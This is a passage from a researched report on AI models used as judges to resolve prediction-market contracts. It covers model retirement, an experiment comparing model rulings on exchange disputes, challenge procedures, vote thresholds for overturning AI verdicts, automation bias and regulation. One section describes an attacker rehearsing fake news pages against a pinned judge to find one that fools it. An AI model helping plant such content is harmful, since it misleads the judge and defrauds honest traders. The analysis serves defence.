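Closed models are harder to verify because outsiders have no copy to compare. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider records hashes of the model's intermediate calculations and the customer repeats a selected part of those calculations inside secure hardware. This would work for a closed judge only if the provider agreed to take part. Until providers do, an exchange that pins a closed model has to trust their account of what ran.

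### When the provider withdraws the judge

A provider can also retire a closed model before the contract ends. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave notice on 23 November 2026 that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5, including the exact dated version that a contract would pin, on 22 January 2027. Private DevOps reports that OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove the original GPT-5 and five other dated models on 11 December 2026.

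Going by the dates in their names, GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months and Opus 4.5 less than 15. If a contract on the 2028 presidential election had named either one as its judge in late 2025, it would lose that judge nearly two years before the vote. Researchers face the same problem. *Deprecation notice*, a message on OpenAI's developer forum, gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o Search Preview, one of the five models that Wen and colleagues tested on disputed contracts.

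For short contracts, the exchange can check when the model might be retired. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, often about a year after the date in the model's name, and an exchange could refuse to use a model for any contract that settles after its earliest retirement date. For long contracts, an open model is safer because the exchange can store it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models and may offer old ones again, according to endoflife.date, but a contract can't rely on that possibility.

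The remaining option is to name a successor model in advance, such as the next version from the same company. A 2026 experiment suggests that this can change who wins.

### The Lemon experiment

Lemon is a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. It sends some customer complaints, such as those about unauthorised withdrawals, to Kleros, a dispute-resolution service whose jurors are randomly chosen members of the public. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros describe giving 99 of these cases to AI models, with the same instructions and decision rules that the human jurors had received.

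| Judge | Wins for the customer | Wins for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The two Claude versions agreed on 88 cases. In the other 11, the newer version changed ten rulings from the customer to Lemon and one from Lemon to the customer. The Kleros team attributes this to a stricter view of the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication evidence. The older version found a strong case of fraud. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer had not proved his claim.

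The article reports no repeated runs of the same version, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 11 changes. But it is a poor explanation for why ten of the 11 went the same way, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 85 tries. The uneven split is better evidence of a real change than the models' stated reasons are.

Prediction markets have a similar burden of proof, since many contracts resolve to No if the evidence falls short. If a new version of the judge model required stronger evidence for Yes, it would move money from Yes holders to No holders even though the facts and rules hadn't changed. The exchange should therefore test both versions on the same past disputes before replacing the old one.

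The Kleros team, whose company sells judgement by panel, recommends using panels of several models to average out their leanings. But each of the three models ruled for Lemon in at least 85 of the 99 cases, and averaging can't remove a leaning they share. The article reports only that Opus 4.7 came closer to the human jurors than ChatGPT did, and this doesn't establish which judge was right.

### Practising on a known judge

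Anyone who knows the pinned model and prompt can test the judge before betting. Hall considers this an advantage because traders can allow for the judge's tendencies. Gensyn considers it a danger because attackers can easily exploit errors that follow a pattern.

Gensyn's argument depends on how the judge's errors are spread across the wrong outcomes. Suppose a contract has six possible outcomes and the judge is wrong 5% of the time. If its errors fall evenly on the five wrong outcomes, an attacker who has bet on one of them benefits only 1% of the time. If they all fall on the same outcome and she knows which, she can bet on it and benefit 5% of the time. A Yes-or-No contract has only one wrong answer, so spreading the errors can't help. But the attacker can choose contracts of a type the judge tends to get wrong, or create one herself if the exchange lets her.

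Hall's reply works for habits that everyone can discover, but not for an attack that only one trader has rehearsed. Suppose a fake news page has a 2% chance of fooling the judge. If the attempts are independent, a trader who can test 200 pages on her own copy of the judge has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. She can then publish that page just before the judge searches. Reproducible software makes the rehearsal more reliable, although she still has to guess what else the judge will read. A blind file with a fixed list of outlets is a good defence because it would exclude her page.

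Besides audits, Gensyn suggests paying people who find a judge's biases. This helps most before the exchange pins the model, when it can still switch models or change the prompt.

An exchange could also publish a pool of five judges and pick one at random after trading closes. An attacker would then have to fool all five to be sure of winning. But if the judges differ as much as those in the Lemon experiment, honest traders would be betting partly on which judge is picked.

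## Challenge, appeal and human review

Even a pinned judge with a blind file will get some disputed contracts wrong, so several designs for AI judges let people reverse a verdict. These designs usually include a *challenge window* for objections before the verdict becomes final, such as UMA's two hours. If somebody objects in time, the case goes to other judges, who can uphold the verdict, reverse it, or decide that the contract has no answer or can't be answered yet.

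### Who can object, and what it costs

The table shows what someone could do about an AI verdict under each site's present procedure.

| Site | Who can force a review | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (international) | Anyone | A deposit, typically $750 | A new proposer, then UMA's token holders |
| GenLayer | Anyone | A deposit | A larger group of AI validators |
| Kalshi | Only Kalshi | Nothing | Its Outcome Review Committee |
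| Metaculus | Nobody, but any user can ask | Nothing | Administrators |
| Manifold | Nobody, but any user can ask | Nothing | Moderators |

On Metaculus and Manifold, a user who disagrees with a resolution leaves a comment and asks the staff or moderators to look again. Both sites can correct a resolution later or void the question. Metaculus calls a question *ambiguous* if nobody can establish what happened and *annulled* if the question itself was faulty, and it scores forecasts on neither. Manifold resolves void questions as N/A and returns traders' play money. Late corrections are easy when only points or play money are at stake, but an exchange that has paid out real money can't easily recover it, so it needs to catch errors before it pays.

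A deposit discourages frivolous objections, but it also favours large traders. Suppose a reversal would be worth $600 to one trader and $100,000 to another, and either would lose a $750 deposit if the challenge failed. Ignoring any reward for a successful challenge, the small trader should challenge only if she thinks her chance of success is above about 56% (750 ÷ 1,350), while the large trader needs only a 0.75% chance. The small trader can hope that someone richer on her side will pay, since one challenge protects everyone on that side. But a large trader on the losing side can also afford to delay a correct verdict.

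A more accurate judge also gives people less reason to check its verdicts. Suppose a successful challenge earns a professional checker $375. If the judge is wrong on 5% of contracts, checking one earns $18.75 on average. If it is wrong on 0.1%, checking one earns 38 cents, and a two-hour challenge window may pass without anyone looking. Traders with large positions will still check their own contracts, so the errors nobody catches will mostly be in small markets.

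### Approved proposers and administrators

Polymarket still writes in its documentation that anyone can propose an outcome, but UMA has restricted who can. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reports that UMA approved a new version of its oracle that accepts proposals only from a list of trusted addresses, 37 at the time. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that inexperienced users had often proposed too early, losing their deposits and delaying markets by up to four days. Other users can ask an approved proposer to act, and anyone can still dispute. Where the list applies, an AI proposer must be on it and post a deposit.

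The new oracle also gives administrators considerable power. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited the software that connects it to Polymarket's Protocol V2. "Request managers" can change the deposit, the length of the challenge window and the list of proposers for a single contract. They could deter small challengers to a contentious contract by raising the deposit, or help them by lengthening the window. Even when nobody disputes an answer, only an approved resolver can make it final. OpenZeppelin assumed that all these people act in good faith, so its audit gives no assurance about what would happen if they didn't.

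OpenZeppelin also explains that after the first dispute, the software opens a replacement round and the market follows the latest round. The disputed round still goes to UMA's voters, but their answer doesn't affect Polymarket's market. A trader could therefore win the vote on the first round and still lose when the market resolves.

0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* lists four answers that UMA's oracle can return: Yes, No, unknown and too early. "Too early" sends the contract back for another round. It is meant for events that haven't finished, but Crypto Valley Journal describes it as an option in the Strategy vote, held after the deadline, for voters who found the rules too vague. According to OpenZeppelin, nothing in the software limits how long a contract can keep receiving this answer. An AI proposer as cautious as UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot could keep traders' money locked for a long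 time.

Polymarket can resolve a disputed market itself. PolyNode, a data service, lists a type of event in which an administrator resolves a market by hand and bypasses the oracle, and the Wall Street Journal investigation in Mint reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions. This power is useful when a judge is plainly wrong or a contract is stuck, but awkward when the company has an interest in the answer. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its US exchange that year. The company had opened the exchange to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed over whether that made it "live". The question went to a token vote. If Polymarket had overruled the voters, it would have been settling a bet on its own product launch.

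### Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee

Under Kalshi's rulebook of January 2025, the Outcome Review Committee has three members, appointed by another committee of the board. At least two must be public directors, meaning board members without material ties to the company. Members may not deliberate or vote on a matter in which they have an interest.

1. Before a contract settles, Kalshi may open a review "at its sole discretion", and announces it on its website.
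2. The committee examines the evidence and decides the outcome within 24 hours.
3. Its decision is final.

The committee also decides how to divide the money when nobody can determine the outcome and Kalshi considers the last traded price an unfair settlement. This is a sensible safeguard, because the last price may reflect only traders' guesses about Kalshi's decision. In March 2026, after a backlash over a contract on Iran, Kalshi added a rule on contracts whose main subject dies. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that these contracts can settle at the last price before the death, and that the committee can set a fair value if needed.

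This committee has clear advantages over a token vote for reviewing an AI verdict. It is small, its members answer to a regulated company, and they can't vote on their own bets. But traders can't invoke it. They can send a "Request to Settle", but Shepstone describes this as only a suggestion and found no formal appeal. If Kalshi's staff and its AI adviser, Harrison, made the same mistake, the staff might see no reason to call the committee.

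Shepstone's list of past errors shows how corrections have happened in practice. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly settled several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. Traders who had correctly bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games got only their stakes back. Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's posts about the error drew more than a million views. In 2025 traders complained that Kalshi had paid the wrong side of a contract on how many people watched the Oscars. Kalshi maintained that it was right and did not change the payout. Publicity is a poor substitute for an appeal because a complaint can attract attention without being valid.

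### How large a majority should overturn the AI?

In UMA's system, half the votes are enough to overturn a proposed answer. Gensyn argues that the threshold should be higher when the answer comes from a neutral and accurate AI judge, and derives how much higher.

Let *e* be the judge's error rate and *t* the share of votes needed to overturn its verdict. Suppose one attacker wants the wrong outcome and everyone else votes for the correct one.

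- The judge is right with probability 1 − *e*. The attacker then needs a share *t* of the votes to overturn the verdict. Gensyn measures the ease of an attack as one minus the share it requires, here 1 − *t*. Weighted by its probability, this case contributes (1 − *e*)(1 − *t*).
- The judge is wrong with probability *e*. The attacker now only has to stop the other voters from reaching *t*, for which a share just above 1 − *t* is enough. The ease is *t*, and the case contributes *e* × *t*.

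Gensyn defines the system's *vulnerability* as the larger of the two. Raising the threshold shrinks one and increases the other, so the vulnerability is lowest where they are equal:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *t*) = *et*

Multiplying out gives 1 − *e* − *t* + *et* = *et*, so *t* = 1 − *e*. At that threshold the vulnerability is *e*(1 − *e*).

The table works this out for two error rates. The higher one, 17%, is roughly how often Kota's best panel disagreed with Kalshi.

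| Error rate | Threshold | If the judge is right | If the judge is wrong | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 17% | 50% | 0.415 | 0.085 | 0.415 |
| 17% | 83% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 17% | 95% | 0.042 | 0.162 | 0.162 |

With a 5% error rate, moving from a simple majority to a 95% threshold cuts the vulnerability to a tenth. In the last row, an exchange sets the threshold for a judge it believes is wrong 5% of the time, but the judge is actually wrong 17% of the time. The vulnerability is then more than three times what the exchange expected. The vulnerability figure is only an index for comparing thresholds, since it doesn't include the price of votes or what an attacker could win.

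A high threshold for overturning AI verdicts protects wrong verdicts as well as correct ones. At 95%, anyone with just over 5% of the votes can keep a wrong verdict in place. UMA.rocks, the group that votes for many token holders, cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to Mint, so it could have done this alone. At the 83% threshold, blocking a change takes 17% of the votes. The trader who pushed through the false outcome in the Ukraine minerals deal market had about 25%, enough to block a change at either threshold.

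Votes are also cheap compared with the bets they decide. Shepstone put the market value of UMA's tokens at about $44 million in February 2026, so 5% of them would be worth about $2.2 million. Buying that many quickly would raise the price, but the buyer could sell the tokens afterwards.

A high threshold can also block a reversal when there is no attacker. Gensyn's derivation assumes that every honest voter sees the truth, but in real disputes some don't. In the last vote on Zelenskyy's suit, 5.44% of the votes went to Yes. If an AI judge had ruled Yes and the threshold had been 95%, its verdict would have stood even though more than 94% of the votes opposed it. Mint describes a contract on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, in which 87% voted that a truce with the Lebanese government counted. That majority could not have reversed an AI judge that read the rules the other way at a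 95% threshold, but could have at 83%.

An exchange could soften this by reviewing a case further when the share of voters rejecting the AI verdict falls between 50% and the threshold. If 87% reject it, for example, the exchange could send the case to a panel whose members have no bets on it instead of letting the verdict stand.

Because people challenge only a small share of verdicts, *e* should be the judge's error rate on contracts that reach a vote, which will usually be higher than its overall error rate. Gensyn suggests varying the threshold with the judge's confidence in each case. Going by Kota's results, a confident unanimous panel would get a threshold of about 98%, and a split panel about 58%. This works only if the confidence is accurate and does not depend on the market. A judge that has read the same false report on ten pages may be very confident, and a high threshold would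 then protect its error.

For a contract with many possible outcomes, Gensyn's formula can set the threshold even higher. If a judge's 5% error rate is spread evenly across five wrong outcomes, an attacker who has bet on one of them gains only 1% of the time, and the best threshold against her is 99%. But just over 1% of the votes could then block a correction, which seems a poor tradeoff for any exchange whose voters sometimes disagree in good faith.

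The argument also depends on the judge being neutral. If the market can influence the judge, the error rate is no longer fixed, and in the worst case the attacker can choose it. The vulnerability is then the larger of *t* and 1 − *t*, which is lowest, at one half, under a simple majority. Gensyn concludes that UMA cannot get its vulnerability below 50%, because its human proposers can see the market.

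Most exposed AI judges would fall between these cases. If a trader can raise a judge's error rate from 5% to 13% by moving the price, the vulnerability at a 95% threshold rises from 0.048 to 0.124. An exchange should therefore test how much the price influences its judge before making the judge's verdicts hard to overturn.

### Voters who have bets on the answer

The human voters have usually seen the price and the argument too, and some have money on the result. The Journal found voters with a stake in nearly one in five disputes. It also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters over the previous year to Polymarket accounts.

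These figures don't show how often a conflict of interest changed a result. They give a voter with a small bet and few tokens the same weight as one with a large bet and many tokens. The Journal could count only wallets it could connect to a trading account, so the true number of conflicts may be higher. A few large holders dominate the voting, which makes the problem more serious. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

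UMA penalises people who vote with the minority, but the penalty is too small to outweigh a large bet. It is 0.1% of the stake, so someone with $100,000 in staked tokens loses $100 by voting for the losing side. If she has also bet $5,000 on that side, she has good reason to vote for it whenever she might change the result. Usually she can't, because her tokens are about 0.2% of the total, but a very large holder, or someone whose arguments on Discord sway others, has a real incentive to do so.

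A member of UMA.rocks' voting committee known as Scout admitted to the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while taking part in the votes on them. He defended the practice, saying that voters without bets spend "five minutes max" on research, whereas those with money at stake look for the best answer. UMA.rocks had fired him in April over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied.

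Scout is right that unpaid voters have little reason to work hard. But a bet gives a voter a reason to look for arguments for one side and, if she buys after making up her mind, to stick to her view. An exchange could pay reviewers for their time and bar them from trading the contract, as courts and Kalshi's committee do in their own ways. UMA would find a ban hard to enforce because most of its voters are anonymous.

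This also limits what an exchange can learn about its AI judge from a human vote. If the judge and the voters both followed the market price, their agreement is weak evidence that either was right. If voters with bets on the outcome overturn the judge's ruling, they may be replacing a correct ruling with a wrong one.

### Reviewers who have already seen the machine's answer

A reviewer who has no bet on the outcome can still defer to the AI. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice *automation bias*, and much of the evidence for it comes from medicine.

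Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This result is a concern for any exchange that relies on a human reviewer to catch an AI judge's mistakes, because the radiologists did badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

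Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them answer first. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, though people liked them less.

Deciding first also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They seem to have become attached to their own answers.

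In a hypothetical case, an exchange's AI judge rules on 1,000 disputed Yes-or-No contracts and gets 900 right. A human reviewer, who decides each case before seeing the judge's ruling, is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the judge's.

- She disagrees with 80 of the 100 wrong verdicts and with 180 of the 900 right ones.
- The AI judge is therefore right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. If her view always prevailed, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%.
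- If another reviewer, also right 80% of the time, settles the 260 disagreements without seeing either answer, accuracy rises to 92.8%.

The reviewer is less accurate than the AI judge but still useful, because her disagreements show which verdicts to recheck. If seeing the AI's verdicts first had led her to accept half of the errors she would otherwise have questioned, 40 more errors would have gone unnoticed. Her review also helps less if she and the judge read the same misleading articles.

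Several current procedures make the mistake of letting people see an earlier answer before they give their own. On GenLayer, validators begin an appeal by reading the verdict they are reviewing. UMA's bot published its recommendations on X, where voters could read them before voting. Kalshi's routine checks avoid the problem if both employees enter their answers before they see Harrison's.

Researchers have not shown that people who settle contracts behave like radiologists. A reviewer of a disputed contract usually has more time than a radiologist, and can read the AI judge's reasons and check its sources. But when the dispute is about something like whether a jacket counts as part of a suit, she has no firm fact to help her resist a confident verdict.

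### Rules from outside

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges such as Kalshi but mostly leaves individual resolutions to them. Kalshi split the money in its market on Cardi B's halftime appearance, while Polymarket paid Yes in full. A trader then complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. Steptoe reports that the agency distanced itself from the dispute and emphasised that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks.

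The way contracts define their outcomes matters to the CFTC because its rules allow exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* summarises a staff letter of March 2026, under which an exchange should describe how it will settle a contract and identify the specific data sources. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the staff encourage official reports or league data over a "consensus of yet-to-be-determined sources". An AI judge restricted to named sources would fit that advice much better than one that searches the open web. Clearer contracts would also fit it better than the suit contract, which relied on "a consensus of credible reporting".

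The letter is guidance, and the CFTC has not written rules for AI judges. The rule it proposed in June 2026 is about which types of event contract an exchange may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets* reports that in November 2026 the agency was also investigating both large exchanges, Kalshi over whether it had properly notified the agency of new contracts and Polymarket over whether it had kept American users off its offshore exchange. Neither investigation concerns how the companies decide outcomes.

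The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to help interpret facts and law. The same applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and under the Act those people should be aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

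It is unclear whether the Act would cover an AI judge on a prediction market. An exchange could argue that resolving a contract is an ordinary step in carrying it out, like reading a share price. That argument is weaker once two sides have submitted evidence and the judge has to choose between their readings of the rules, because this looks much more like arbitration.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties check the summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs the final award.

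Prediction markets could copy the step in which the parties check the summary, which would let traders point out a missing photograph or a misread rule before the judge decides. The human review is less reassuring, because the arbitrator starts from the machine's draft. If she wrote down a provisional ruling before opening the draft, the review would take longer, but the association could then count how often she and the machine disagree.
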